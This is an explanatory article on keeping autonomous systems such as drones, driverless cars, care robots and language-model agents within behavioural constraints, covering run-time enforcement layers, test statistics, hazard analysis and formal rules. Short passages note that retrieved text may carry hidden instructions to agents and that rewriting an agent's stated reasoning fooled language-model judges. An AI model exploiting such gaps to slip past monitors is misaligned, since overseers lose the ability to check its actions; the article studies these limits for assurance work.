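# Life-cycle governance and architectural enforcement of behavioural constraints in autonomous systems

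## What it means to constrain an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots, drones that plan their own routes, and software agents that use a language model to read a request, run commands and edit files. Some cases are borderline. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a robot that finds its own path to a destination set by a remote controller. They distinguish a system's level of autonomy, roughly how far a person can step away from it, from its scope, how much of the work it does by itself. A vacuum cleaner that also plans its cleaning times has more scope than one that only steers round the furniture, and it may well need more supervision.

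Legal definitions of autonomy sometimes differ from engineering ones. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), which governs drone flights in the European Union, an operation counts as autonomous only if the remote pilot cannot intervene. If a drone chooses its own route while a pilot watches and can stop it, an engineer would call the drone autonomous, but the flight is not legally an "autonomous operation".

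A behavioural constraint states, for given conditions, a limit on what an autonomous system may do ("never fly above 120 metres") or a duty it must meet ("land when the battery runs low"). If a machine follows a fixed script, an engineer can read the script and look for violations. But an autonomous system chooses its actions to suit the situation, and it will eventually face one that nobody has tested.

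Constraining an autonomous system takes both organisational work and a suitable architecture. People have to find, write down, check and maintain each constraint over the system's life cycle, from concept and requirements through design, building, testing and approval to operation, change and retirement. The system's components must also be arranged so that something stops the system when it reaches a limit.

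### Controller, monitor and fallback

The usual architecture separates the component that performs the task from the components that keep it within its limits. The primary controller normally decides what the system does. It is capable but unproven, and is often trained rather than programmed. While the system runs, a monitor checks the system's state, or the primary controller's proposed action, against a constraint. If the state or action fails the check, a fallback controller takes over. The fallback may be a simple routine that stops the machine, or just a safe action that replaces the proposed one.

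The monitor, the fallback and the switching logic together make up the enforcement layer. Every action has to pass through this layer. If the primary controller can reach the motors (or, for a software agent, the database) by another route, the layer guarantees nothing. Engineers call this way of keeping an unproven component within limits run-time assurance.

The unproven component can even be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, a system the US Air Force had begun fitting in 2014, detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000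 feet above the desert.

Auto GCAS does not need to model why a pilot might dive, and this independence also makes run-time assurance attractive for learned controllers. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the safety argument for the run-time assurance layer does not depend on how the primary controller works, so developers can replace that controller without repeating the argument. They caution that run-time assurance is meant to raise confidence in safety, and that developers still need some confidence in the primary controller itself.

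### Origins

Devices that block a dangerous action are much older than software. In 1856 John Saxby patented a mechanism that locked railway points and signals together, so that a signalman could not clear a signal for a diverging route before setting the points for it. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, the physicist Norman Hilberry stood ready with an axe to cut the emergency shutdown line; later reactors have shutdown systems built in. Aircraft makers applied the same idea in software. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex, highly optimised controller alongside a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the envelope of that simpler design. Computer scientists also studied what a supervising program can do in principle. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System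 Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a progression from "security automata", which can only block a program's execution, through "edit automata", which can drop or insert actions, to versions that take account of time. In the newest work, the supervised components are learned. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes supervising vehicles and drones that contain large general-purpose models, using a two-controller design called Simplex. This is harder than what Saxby's mechanism did, because a learned controller can call for any mixture of thrust and heading at any moment, while his mechanism had to rule out only a finite list of lever positions.

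### An inspection drone

One example is a drone that inspects buildings and masts for damage. Its primary controller is a flight planner, a neural network that has learned from earlier flights how to choose a route and a speed. The drone has a full speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can brake at 5 m/s². At full speed it needs 15 / 5 = 3 seconds to stop, and in that time it covers 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres.

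Constraint A requires the drone to stay inside its permitted airspace. Under European rules, the operator plans the flight within a "flight geography" surrounded by a contingency volume, which the drone may enter only while carrying out contingency procedures. Together, the two form the operational volume. A buffer on the ground protects people below if the drone leaves that volume. National authorities also establish geographical zones that restrict or exclude drones. To respect constraint A, the drone needs a correct map and a good estimate of its own position.

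Constraint B requires the drone to keep 10 metres from people. A map cannot show where people are, so the drone has to find them with its camera, and a perception error can cause a breach. Taken literally, the constraint also covers the technician who launches the drone. Whoever writes it must decide whether to keep that meaning or limit it to "uninvolved persons", the European regulation's narrower category for people who take no part in the operation or do not know the operator's safety instructions.

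Suppose the drone is flying at full speed towards someone 30 metres away. It still satisfies constraint B, because it is more than 10 metres from the person. But even if it brakes immediately, it will stop 7.5 metres away, so braking can no longer prevent a breach. Engineers define the safe set as the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the constraint satisfied, and this drone has left it. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point with a car that has not yet crashed but is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour.

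### Testing, formal verification, monitoring and enforcement

Four activities bear on whether the drone keeps to constraint A. People often confuse them, partly because the terms overlap. "Verification" can mean any check that a system meets its requirements, including tests, and "runtime verification" is a common name for monitoring.

Testing samples the system's behaviour before release. The drone's developers might fly it through a thousand simulated inspections and fifty real ones, in different winds and around buildings of different shapes, and count how often it leaves its airspace. Each exit gives them a fault to investigate. If there are none, they have evidence about similar flights, but the statistical conclusions they can draw from it are limited. Sarwar and colleagues add that simulations rest on simplified models, so a drone that never leaves its airspace in simulation may still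 do so outdoors.

Formal verification replaces the sample with a proof about a model or a program, and the proof covers every case the model allows. Proving constraint A for the learned planner is mostly out of reach. Zheng and colleagues report severe difficulties in applying formal verification directly to large learned models, both because of the models' size and because it is hard to state exactly what to prove. A braking rule is much easier to verify. Suppose the rule is "brake fully once the boundary is 22.5 metres away", and the model assumes that the drone never exceeds 15 m/s, reacts instantly and always brakes at 5 m/s². The stopping-distance formula above then proves that the drone will not cross the boundary, whatever its angle of approach. The proof remains valid for the model even when the real drone violates the model's assumptions. If a tailwind cuts the braking to 4 m/s²,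 the stopping distance grows to about 28 metres and the drone ends up more than 5 metres outside its airspace.

Monitoring detects and reports an actual or impending breach during operation. The *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945*, published by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), requires drones in classes C1 to C3 to have a "geo-awareness" function, which holds data on airspace limits and warns the remote pilot of a potential breach. It is then up to the pilot to keep the drone within those limits, so the warning works only if the pilot can respond. In the F-16 over Arizona, the pilot was unconscious when a recorded voice called "altitude" and then "pull up". Developers can also check flight logs against the map afterwards, which is too late to prevent a breach on that flight but may expose a fault that testing missed.

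Enforcement prevents the breach or corrects it. For constraint A, the enforcement layer would compare the drone's position and speed with the map many times a second. When the distance to the boundary shrank to the stopping distance plus a margin, the layer would discard the planner's command and brake the drone to a hover. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1058* (2020) also sets a similar legal requirement for a drone class it created, C6. Drones in this class must be able to keep themselves within horizontal and vertical limits that the operator can program. The pilot must also have a way to force the drone down that works independently of both the automatic flight control and the limiting device, in case either fails. The manufacturer must state how large a contingency volume the drone needs to allow for position error, reaction time and the correcting manoeuvre. For the inspection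 drone, the correcting manoeuvre alone takes 22.5 metres.

An intervention can be much gentler than an emergency stop. Sarwar and colleagues work through the case of a car that travels at 10 m/s, 95 metres behind a vehicle doing a steady 50 km/h, and must keep a gap of more than 10 metres. A faulty cruise controller calls for acceleration after one, two and three seconds and again after nine, and without supervision the gap eventually falls below the limit. Their enforcement layer follows a model of the car that permits acceleration only while the gap is at least 100 metres, and it edits the stream of commands accordingly:

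| Time (s) | What the enforcement layer does |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | Holds back the first command to accelerate until 1.29 s, when the gap has grown to 100 m |
| 2.00 and 3.00 | Lets both commands to accelerate through |
| 5.22 | Inserts a command to cruise, because the gap has shrunk to 100 m again |
| 9.00 | Drops the new command to accelerate, with the gap at about 79 m |
| 10.67 | Inserts a command to slow down |

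The gap stays above 10 metres throughout. A monitor would have needed the same measurements and much of the same model, but it would only have issued a warning.

Of the four, only enforcement can change what happens on a flight nobody foresaw, but it depends on the other three. The enforcement layer needs a monitor to trigger it, and its designers need proofs and tests to show that the braking rule is correct and that the brakes perform as the rule assumes.

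### Why the life cycle and the architecture need each other

An enforcement layer can act only on constraints that somebody wrote down. Suppose a hospital next to the inspection site has a helipad. Someone has to notice it during the hazard analysis, turn "keep clear of the helipad" into coordinates and heights, load them into the drone and correct them if the hospital moves the pad. If the analysts miss the helipad, the drone may fly over it even though the enforcement layer works as designed. The European product rules address part of this process by requiring the geo-awareness function to have an interface for loading and updating the airspace data, and by requiring that updates not corrupt the data. The interface does not supply zones that nobody has defined.

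A rule in a drone's operations manual forbidding flights over the helipad has no effect on the neural network that chooses the drone's routes unless some component implements the rule as a check that can stop the drone.

The drone maker DJI has moved a constraint from one to the other. Since 2013 its drones had carried a geofencing system meant to keep pilots from straying into restricted airspace, such as around airports and prisons. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its American flight apps would show its former "no-fly zones" as "enhanced warning zones", in which the app alerts the pilot and leaves the decision to them. This software update moved the technical constraint from enforcement to monitoring, but the legal constraint remained, since pilots still needed authorisation from the Federal Aviation Administration to fly there. DJI argued that operators bear the final responsibility,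 and that the rules and the means of identifying drones from the ground had matured since 2013. European standard-setters have left the same choice open in CEN's *Aerospace series*, where the draft part on geo-awareness requires drones to detect a potential breach and raise an alert, but makes preventing it optional. An alert may be enough for a hobbyist flying by hand, but it does much less for an inspection drone whose planner cannot act on a message to the pilot.

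Zheng and colleagues describe what the running system needs from the earlier stages. Testing supplies known failure modes and the data for setting the monitor's thresholds. Formal verification supplies properties that engineers can turn into monitors and enforceable limits. They propose keeping the written specifications under version control and revising them along with the model, its training data and the conditions of use, since any of these can change after release. The hardware can change too. If the operator fits a heavier camera that weakens the drone's braking, and nobody recalculates the distance at which the enforcement layer steps in, it will step in too late and the drone will cross the line.

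## What testing alone can show

Suppose the inspection drone completes its fifty real test flights without leaving its airspace. Its developers still can't conclude that it will never stray in service, because a drone that strays on one flight in a hundred would complete fifty flights without straying about 60% of the time.

### The 3/n rule

Let p be the chance of a failure in any one trial. Assume that p stays the same throughout and that one trial does not affect the next. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on p, the developers look for the value at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

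(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a campaign of n flights would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure, so 3/n is called a 95% upper confidence bound. Fifty clean flights give a bound of 6%. A thousand clean simulated flights give 0.3%, but only for the simulated drone. Even if the simulator were perfect, an operator flying 10,000 inspections a year could not rule out thirty exits a year. A single failure during the campaign raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

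The rule works equally well for miles or hours. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the exact version of the formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would need to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

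That case requires the least driving, because it assumes a car that never kills anyone. If the cars were about as deadly as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far. Measuring more common events takes far less driving. Police and other official records show about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

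Aviation sets a harder target. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that a catastrophic failure has to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. That life amounts to between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate can be no worse than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. They estimate that testing for this would take about 10⁹ hours, or 115,000 years, and more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once. Their estimate uses a weaker standard than 95% confidence. They reason that, with no other information, n hours without a failure give a 50–50 chance of another n hours without one. Reaching 95% confidence under the 3/n rule would take three times as long.

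### What prior knowledge adds

Airliner makers analyse the design and verify the software rather than relying on 115,000 years of tests. This work gives them reasons to expect a low failure rate before the first test flight. Bayesian inference is the usual way to combine such reasons with test results. An assessor assigns probabilities to all the possible failure rates, then revises them as results come in. Nobody knows enough to assign all these probabilities, so assessors tend to pick a mathematically convenient curve. When the test data contain few failures or none, the arbitrary details of that curve can decide the result.

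In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. The method then finds the probability distribution that fits those beliefs and leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reworked the RAND calculation in this way. Their imaginary company has set out to build cars 100 times safer than human drivers, a goal of ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. Before road testing it has a confidence θ of 90% that it has met the goal. It wants to establish something more modest, that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers (p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). In the least favourable spread, the cars either only just meet the goal, with probability θ, or are a hair worse than human drivers. After n miles without a death, the confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers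 is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

At the start, the odds are 9 to 1 that the car meets the goal. A car with the human death rate has a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, while a car that meets the goal has a 99% chance. Covering that distance without a death therefore roughly doubles the odds to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. The company needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

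With a prior confidence of only 10%, supporting the same claim takes 476 million miles, more than Kalra and Paddock required. With no prior confidence, the formula gives zero for every n. No number of failure-free miles can support a claim stricter than the original goal. Failures also increase the mileage required. If the company's cars have been involved in 43 deaths and it wants to show a death rate 20% better than the human one, it would need about 79 billion miles by Zhao and colleagues' calculation, compared with 5 billion by the classical method.

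For aircraft, Bloomfield and Rushby start from 95% confidence that design and verification have left no dangerous fault in the system. Given that confidence, they say, n hours without a failure make another 10n hours without one likely. They then apply this reasoning in stages, which they call bootstrapping. The 10⁹ hours cover the lifetime of the whole fleet, but the few aircraft in service in the first year fly perhaps 10⁵ hours in total, and 10⁴ hours of testing are enough to support that. A first year without failures then supports a second year with more aircraft, and so on.

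Most of the final confidence comes from the engineers' initial 95% confidence that the system is fault-free. A fault-free system survives any number of hours, so the chance of a clean first year is at least 95% before any testing. Under the worst-case assumption about the other 5%, n clean hours of testing raise the chance of 10n more to about 96%. If the engineers had started with 50% confidence, that chance would be only about 60% after the same test.

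The behaviour of learned components emerges from training, and nobody understands it well enough to justify a figure like 95%, so Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems containing such components may not qualify for the method. Zhao and colleagues instead seek the prior confidence in the relatively simple safety subsystems that many driverless cars have, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Developers can verify these subsystems by conventional means. An enforcement layer could play this role for the inspection drone if it is simple enough to verify and does not depend on a neural network.

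### What more trials cannot fix

All these calculations assume that the system in service is the one the developers tested, working in the same conditions. Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much more testing is needed when the conditions change. Suppose the company has driven its 69 million clean miles in City A and wants to move to City B. If it is certain that the cars will be no more dangerous there, it needs no further miles. If it is 99% certain, it needs another 19 million, and if it is 80% certain, it needs another 170 million, more than twice the City A total.

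This happens even though the company knows more than it did when it started, because it began in City A with 90% confidence in a very demanding goal, and for City B it has only the weaker belief that the cars will do no worse than before. Beyond a certain point, extra clean miles in City A increase the number needed in City B, because they also fit with City A being exceptionally easy and City B not. The same arithmetic applies when the company stays in one city and replaces version A of its software with version B.

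Test records can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or steps in. The monitor can fail by not acting when it should (a missed intervention) or by acting when it does not need to (a false intervention). If the car brakes and nothing happens, analysts must reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to determine whether braking was necessary. Coarse logs record only that the monitor failed, not in which way. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious use of such logs can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

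A software agent's behaviour can also change without an update, because many agents keep a memory of earlier sessions that affects what they do next. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, imagine an agent that maintains a picture of ship movements for a naval task group. At each change of watch, it gives the new officer its observations and inferences without marking which is which. After some weeks, it is working from accumulated inferences that did not exist during testing, but its version number is the same, so nothing prompts a new test. The navy could freeze the memory, but the agent's purpose is to carry the picture over from one watch to the next.

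### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Memory is one of several properties of agents that Richard and colleagues set against established test methods. They screened 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 practices. To count, a practice had to be a distinct activity, described well enough to show what it examines, at which stage and against what criterion. They then worked out what each method presupposes about the system under test, keeping an assumption only if the description stated it or directly implied it. A dozen interviews with specialists, whom they chose through personal contacts, helped them interpret the results. They ended up with eight assumptions and concluded that agents weaken all of them:

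| What testers assume | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents put together new sequences of actions, and similar requests can lead to very different ones |
| They can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose their own sources while running, and retrieved text may contain hidden instructions |
| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | Tools and further agents can join after approval |
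| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow during a run |
| Results hold until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new version |
| The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder their priorities, and sensible adaptation can look the same as drift |
| Components behave in combination as they did alone | Agents exchange free text, and outputs that are valid separately may conflict |
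| A human operator can step in | Opaque, fast-moving systems leave operators little time, and approval becomes routine |

Testing a sample from each class of outputs can miss a harmful one. For example, an agent that allocates forces might propose two transfers, one that moves a maintenance unit between support areas and another that removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts outputs by type would file both under "unit reassignment" and might try only the harmless one.

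The inspection drone strains fewer of these assumptions. Its planner does not learn between updates, and it produces only routes and speeds.

The review is better evidence about the test methods than about the agents. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments, and inferred most of the strain on the methods from the properties of agents and the descriptions of the methods. Classified programmes and the informal habits of test teams may already deal with some of the gaps. Still, the results matter for the 3/n rule, which is valid only for independent trials of an unchanging system. If a thousand test runs of an agent share the same accumulated memory, they may amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials.

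Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented practices cannot support a broad claim that such a system behaves acceptably. They think that if the methods mature, developers could still defend narrower claims, such as that the agent is trustworthy in a limited role under stated conditions. The model for this is a driverless car's operational design domain, meaning the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which its developers designed it. A battlefield is harder to describe in advance, partly because an opponent is trying to change it.

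Another claim is that evaluators can recognise an unsafe plan from the agent's steps, even when its final answer looks acceptable. Language models can do some of this checking, but they are unreliable judges. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. They consider such judges better suited to exploration than to certification.

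Developers could also claim to have measured how much the agent varies from run to run. That would be a useful start, because in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents, the reported improvement was smaller than the design's own random variation.

The remaining claim on their list, about enforcement, is that a component checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before the agent can carry them out. Testers can examine that check without predicting every plan the agent might produce. Some evidence about agents can still come only from their use in service, and Richard and colleagues would give that evidence an expiry date.

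### The case for testing

Sifakis and Harel (2023) argue in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate an autonomous system as a whole. A proof needs a model of the system and its surroundings, and a car in city traffic is too complex for established modelling techniques. Whole-system tests can also expose hazards that no constraint covers, which an enforcement layer cannot do.

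Sifakis and Harel criticise current practice and reject the idea that a low failure rate per simulated mile nearly guarantees safety, because some simulated miles are much more informative than others. For example, a million miles on an empty motorway provide little evidence about how a vehicle handles junctions. Sifakis and Harel propose a test bench in which a scenario generator steers simulated traffic towards risky situations while a monitor checks each run against formal rules.

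Developers would need a measure of coverage to know when they have tested enough. Programmers can report what share of their code a test has exercised, but traffic has no obvious equivalent because nobody has a complete list of requirements and scenarios. Developers can partly address this by grouping scenarios that ought to give the same result, such as three cars following one another in a lane at similar speeds, and testing one from each group. Simulators can also limit testing, since many industrial ones run on game engines, which produce convincing pictures but often lack the precisely defined states that a monitor has to check.

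Real driving has meanwhile reached the scale that Kalra and Paddock calculated, though in commercial service and not, as they had considered, before release. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to the end of June 2026. Its safety hub compares the crashes on those miles with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

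| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain these differences. In the bottom row, Waymo's cars were in about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. The choice of benchmark matters more than chance, but not enough to reverse the result. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an outside study of roughly 50 million miles that also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, at 1.28 crashes per million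 miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

Waymo's driving record settles how its cars compare with human drivers on injuries, serious injuries (counted together with deaths) and airbag deployments, on ordinary streets in the cities where it operates. It also settles the comparison for many kinds of crash. At junctions, for instance, Waymo's cars had 12 crashes with an airbag deployment where human drivers would have had 241. For head-on crashes, the figures are 9 and 13, a difference that could be due to chance.

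Waymo's record does not yet settle whether its fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's mileage. Even a record with no deaths would be borderline at the 95% confidence level. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have at most one death, regardless of fault, about one time in five. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it does not publish a separate comparison for them.

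The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and the cities it covers get little or no snow. It does not show how safe any particular software release is, because Waymo pools the miles from all its releases to avoid weakening the statistics. To decide whether a new release is safe enough to carry passengers, Waymo relies on an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Waymo completes this case before the release has driven any of the miles in the table.

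## Turning hazards, laws and norms into rules a machine can check

An enforcement layer compares measurements with a rule, so each constraint must be written in a form that a program can evaluate. Engineers first identify hazards. For each hazard, they state a constraint in words, define its terms as measurable quantities and write it as a formula. They then check the whole set for conflicts and gaps, and often have to return to an earlier step.

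### Finding the hazards

Many hazard analyses concentrate on parts that might fail. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson, 2018) points out that accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between parts that all work. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft about to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, which produces a signal that looks like a touchdown, so the computer switches off the thrusters while the craft is still in the air.

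Analysts look for such cases in four steps when they use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method taught in the handbook. They first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a collision between the inspection drone and a helicopter, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For example, a drone outside its permitted airspace may do no harm on most days, but it could bring down a helicopter approaching the hospital.

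Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands each controller gives and the feedback it receives. A controller can be a person, team, program or language-model agent, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). For the drone, the operator sends a mission to the planner, the planner sends speeds and headings to the flight controller, and position data and video come back as feedback.

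In the third step, the analysts ask when each command would be unsafe. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, observes that context is essential because designers would never include a command that was always unsafe. STPA distinguishes four ways a command can be unsafe. For example, the planner might fail to give the command to brake to a hover as the drone nears the boundary. It might give the command in the wrong place, such as the path of a helicopter. It might give it too late, when the drone is 10 metres from the boundary and needs 22.5 to stop. Or it might cancel the command too soon, while the drone is still drifting outwards.

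Finally, the analysts work out how each of these could come about. The planner might brake late because its map is out of date. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds that a correct command can also fail to take effect, as it might if ice had formed on the propellers. The analysts then turn the findings into constraints. Late braking, for example, leads to the constraint "the drone must start to brake while it can still stop inside its airspace". STPA is a systematic way to examine the system the analysts have drawn, but it may miss the helicopter if they left it out.

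### Constraint A in temporal logic

In words, constraint A is "the drone must stay inside its permitted airspace". To implement it, a programmer would have to decide whether the airspace means the flight geography or the whole operational volume, which also includes the contingency volume around the flight geography. They would also have to decide whether "the drone" means its centre or the tips of its propellers. The program also has only an estimate of the drone's position.

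Suppose the developers choose the operational volume and store it as a polygon with a floor and a ceiling. They find that the estimated position of the drone's centre is never more than 2.5 metres out, and they add half a metre for the drone's own size. They can then write constraint A as

G (airborne → m ≥ 3)

G ("globally") means "at every moment from now on". "Airborne" is true from take-off to landing. The arrow means "if … then", so a drone on the ground satisfies the formula wherever it is. The quantity m is the distance in metres from the drone's estimated position to the nearest point of the boundary, and it is negative when that position is outside the boundary. Engineers call this notation temporal logic because it adds operators for time to ordinary logic.

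Duties need another operator. "Land when the battery runs low" might become

G (charge < 20% → F[0,120] landed)

Here F[0,120] means "at some moment within the next 120 seconds". The developers had to supply both numbers because the natural-language sentence contained neither.

How well a formula works depends on how accurately its terms are linked to the world. If the drone infers "airborne" from a contact switch on its landing gear, and the gear brushes against a mast in flight, the term becomes false and the drone satisfies constraint A wherever it is. The lander had the same fault. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows the problem in software with the rule "send no messages after reading a file". A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the formal rule captures the informal one only if its definition of "send" includes them all. Schneider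 recommends testing a formalisation the way one tests software, by deriving its consequences and running it on scenarios.

### A legal duty as a following distance

Traffic law sets precise limits, such as speed limits, and also imposes a general duty of care, which requires drivers to take reasonable care not to harm others. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a mathematical version of that duty. The model, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), came from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. It aims to ensure that a self-driving car never causes an accident. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by other cars cannot avoid a collision if they swerve into it.

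RSS starts from five common-sense rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the model gives a minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

The rear car travels at speed v and the front car at speed u. The rear car starts to brake after a response time ρ, during which it might still accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If the calculated distance is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

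The formula describes the worst case within those limits, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car speeds up throughout the response time and then brakes as gently as the rule allows. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops. The rear car brakes less hard than the front one, so the gap is smallest either at the start or once both have stopped, and the proof has to check only those two moments.

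Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which is a gap of two seconds. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 0.3 s | 34.1 m |
| Own braking of 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
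| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

All five distances come from the same valid theorem. If a manufacturer sets b to 6 m/s², its cars may follow at 22 metres. On a wet road where the tyres allow braking at only 4 m/s², a car following at the required 22 metres when the car in front brakes would, in the worst case, hit the stopped car at about 12 m/s (44 km/h). The safety claim depends heavily on the assumed parameters, and the proof cannot show that they are right.

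The rear car cannot measure B, the braking limit of the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than assumed, the proof no longer holds. Setting B very high would be safer, but cars would then treat every car ahead as a stationary obstacle and hold up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another. The value of b is also partly a choice. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, defines it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, so raising it may mean only that the car will brake more sharply.

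*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that cars obeying the RSS rules for driving along a lane do not collide. Other traffic situations need their own rules and proofs, and Hasuo warns that a comprehensive set would take an enormous effort. His argument that the following-distance rule meets the five common-sense principles remains informal, because nobody has defined those principles mathematically.

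### Social norms: when, then, unless

Many norms have exceptions, which have exceptions of their own. For example, a care robot should close the door if a patient wants privacy, unless the room is too warm, in which case it should ask. SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns they cover, express such norms in the form "when this happens, then do that, unless …, in which case …".

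De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine such rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with their diet and exercise in a rehabilitation centre. They began with principles such as privacy and dignity, matched them to the robot's abilities, and added exceptions where the principles pulled in different directions. One rule covers the pauses in a training session:

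| Condition | What the robot must do |
|---|---|
| When the patient is not exercising | Show the next exercise after one minute |
| Unless the patient did too few repetitions | Encourage the patient |
| Unless the robot has already done so | Ask the patient, on its screen, how to proceed |
| Unless the exercises have caused a physical problem | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |

Some terms in the nine rules were easy to define, such as "too warm", which means 26 °C or more. Others, such as "particularly distressed", would be much harder for a robot to judge.

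De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts about the rules and revised them after each interview. All four were computing academics who had published on SLEEC rules. One expert's comments led to a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness. The experts disagreed over whether refusing to share a patient's data without consent serves the patient's autonomy or merely meets a legal requirement.

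The researchers then built SLEEC@run.time, an enforcement layer that evaluates the rules while the robot works and passes the resulting duties to the robot's task manager. They tested it on 750 random combinations of conditions, such as "patient asleep, mealtime, low glucose", and it chose the expected duty every time. The delay averaged 76 milliseconds and peaked at 104, which is fast enough for a robot that reminds people to eat.

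This result shows that the software executes the rules faithfully, but not that the rules are right. The researchers derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the software would pass even if a rule were wrong. The test program also supplied the conditions directly, so the robot never had to work out whether a patient was asleep.

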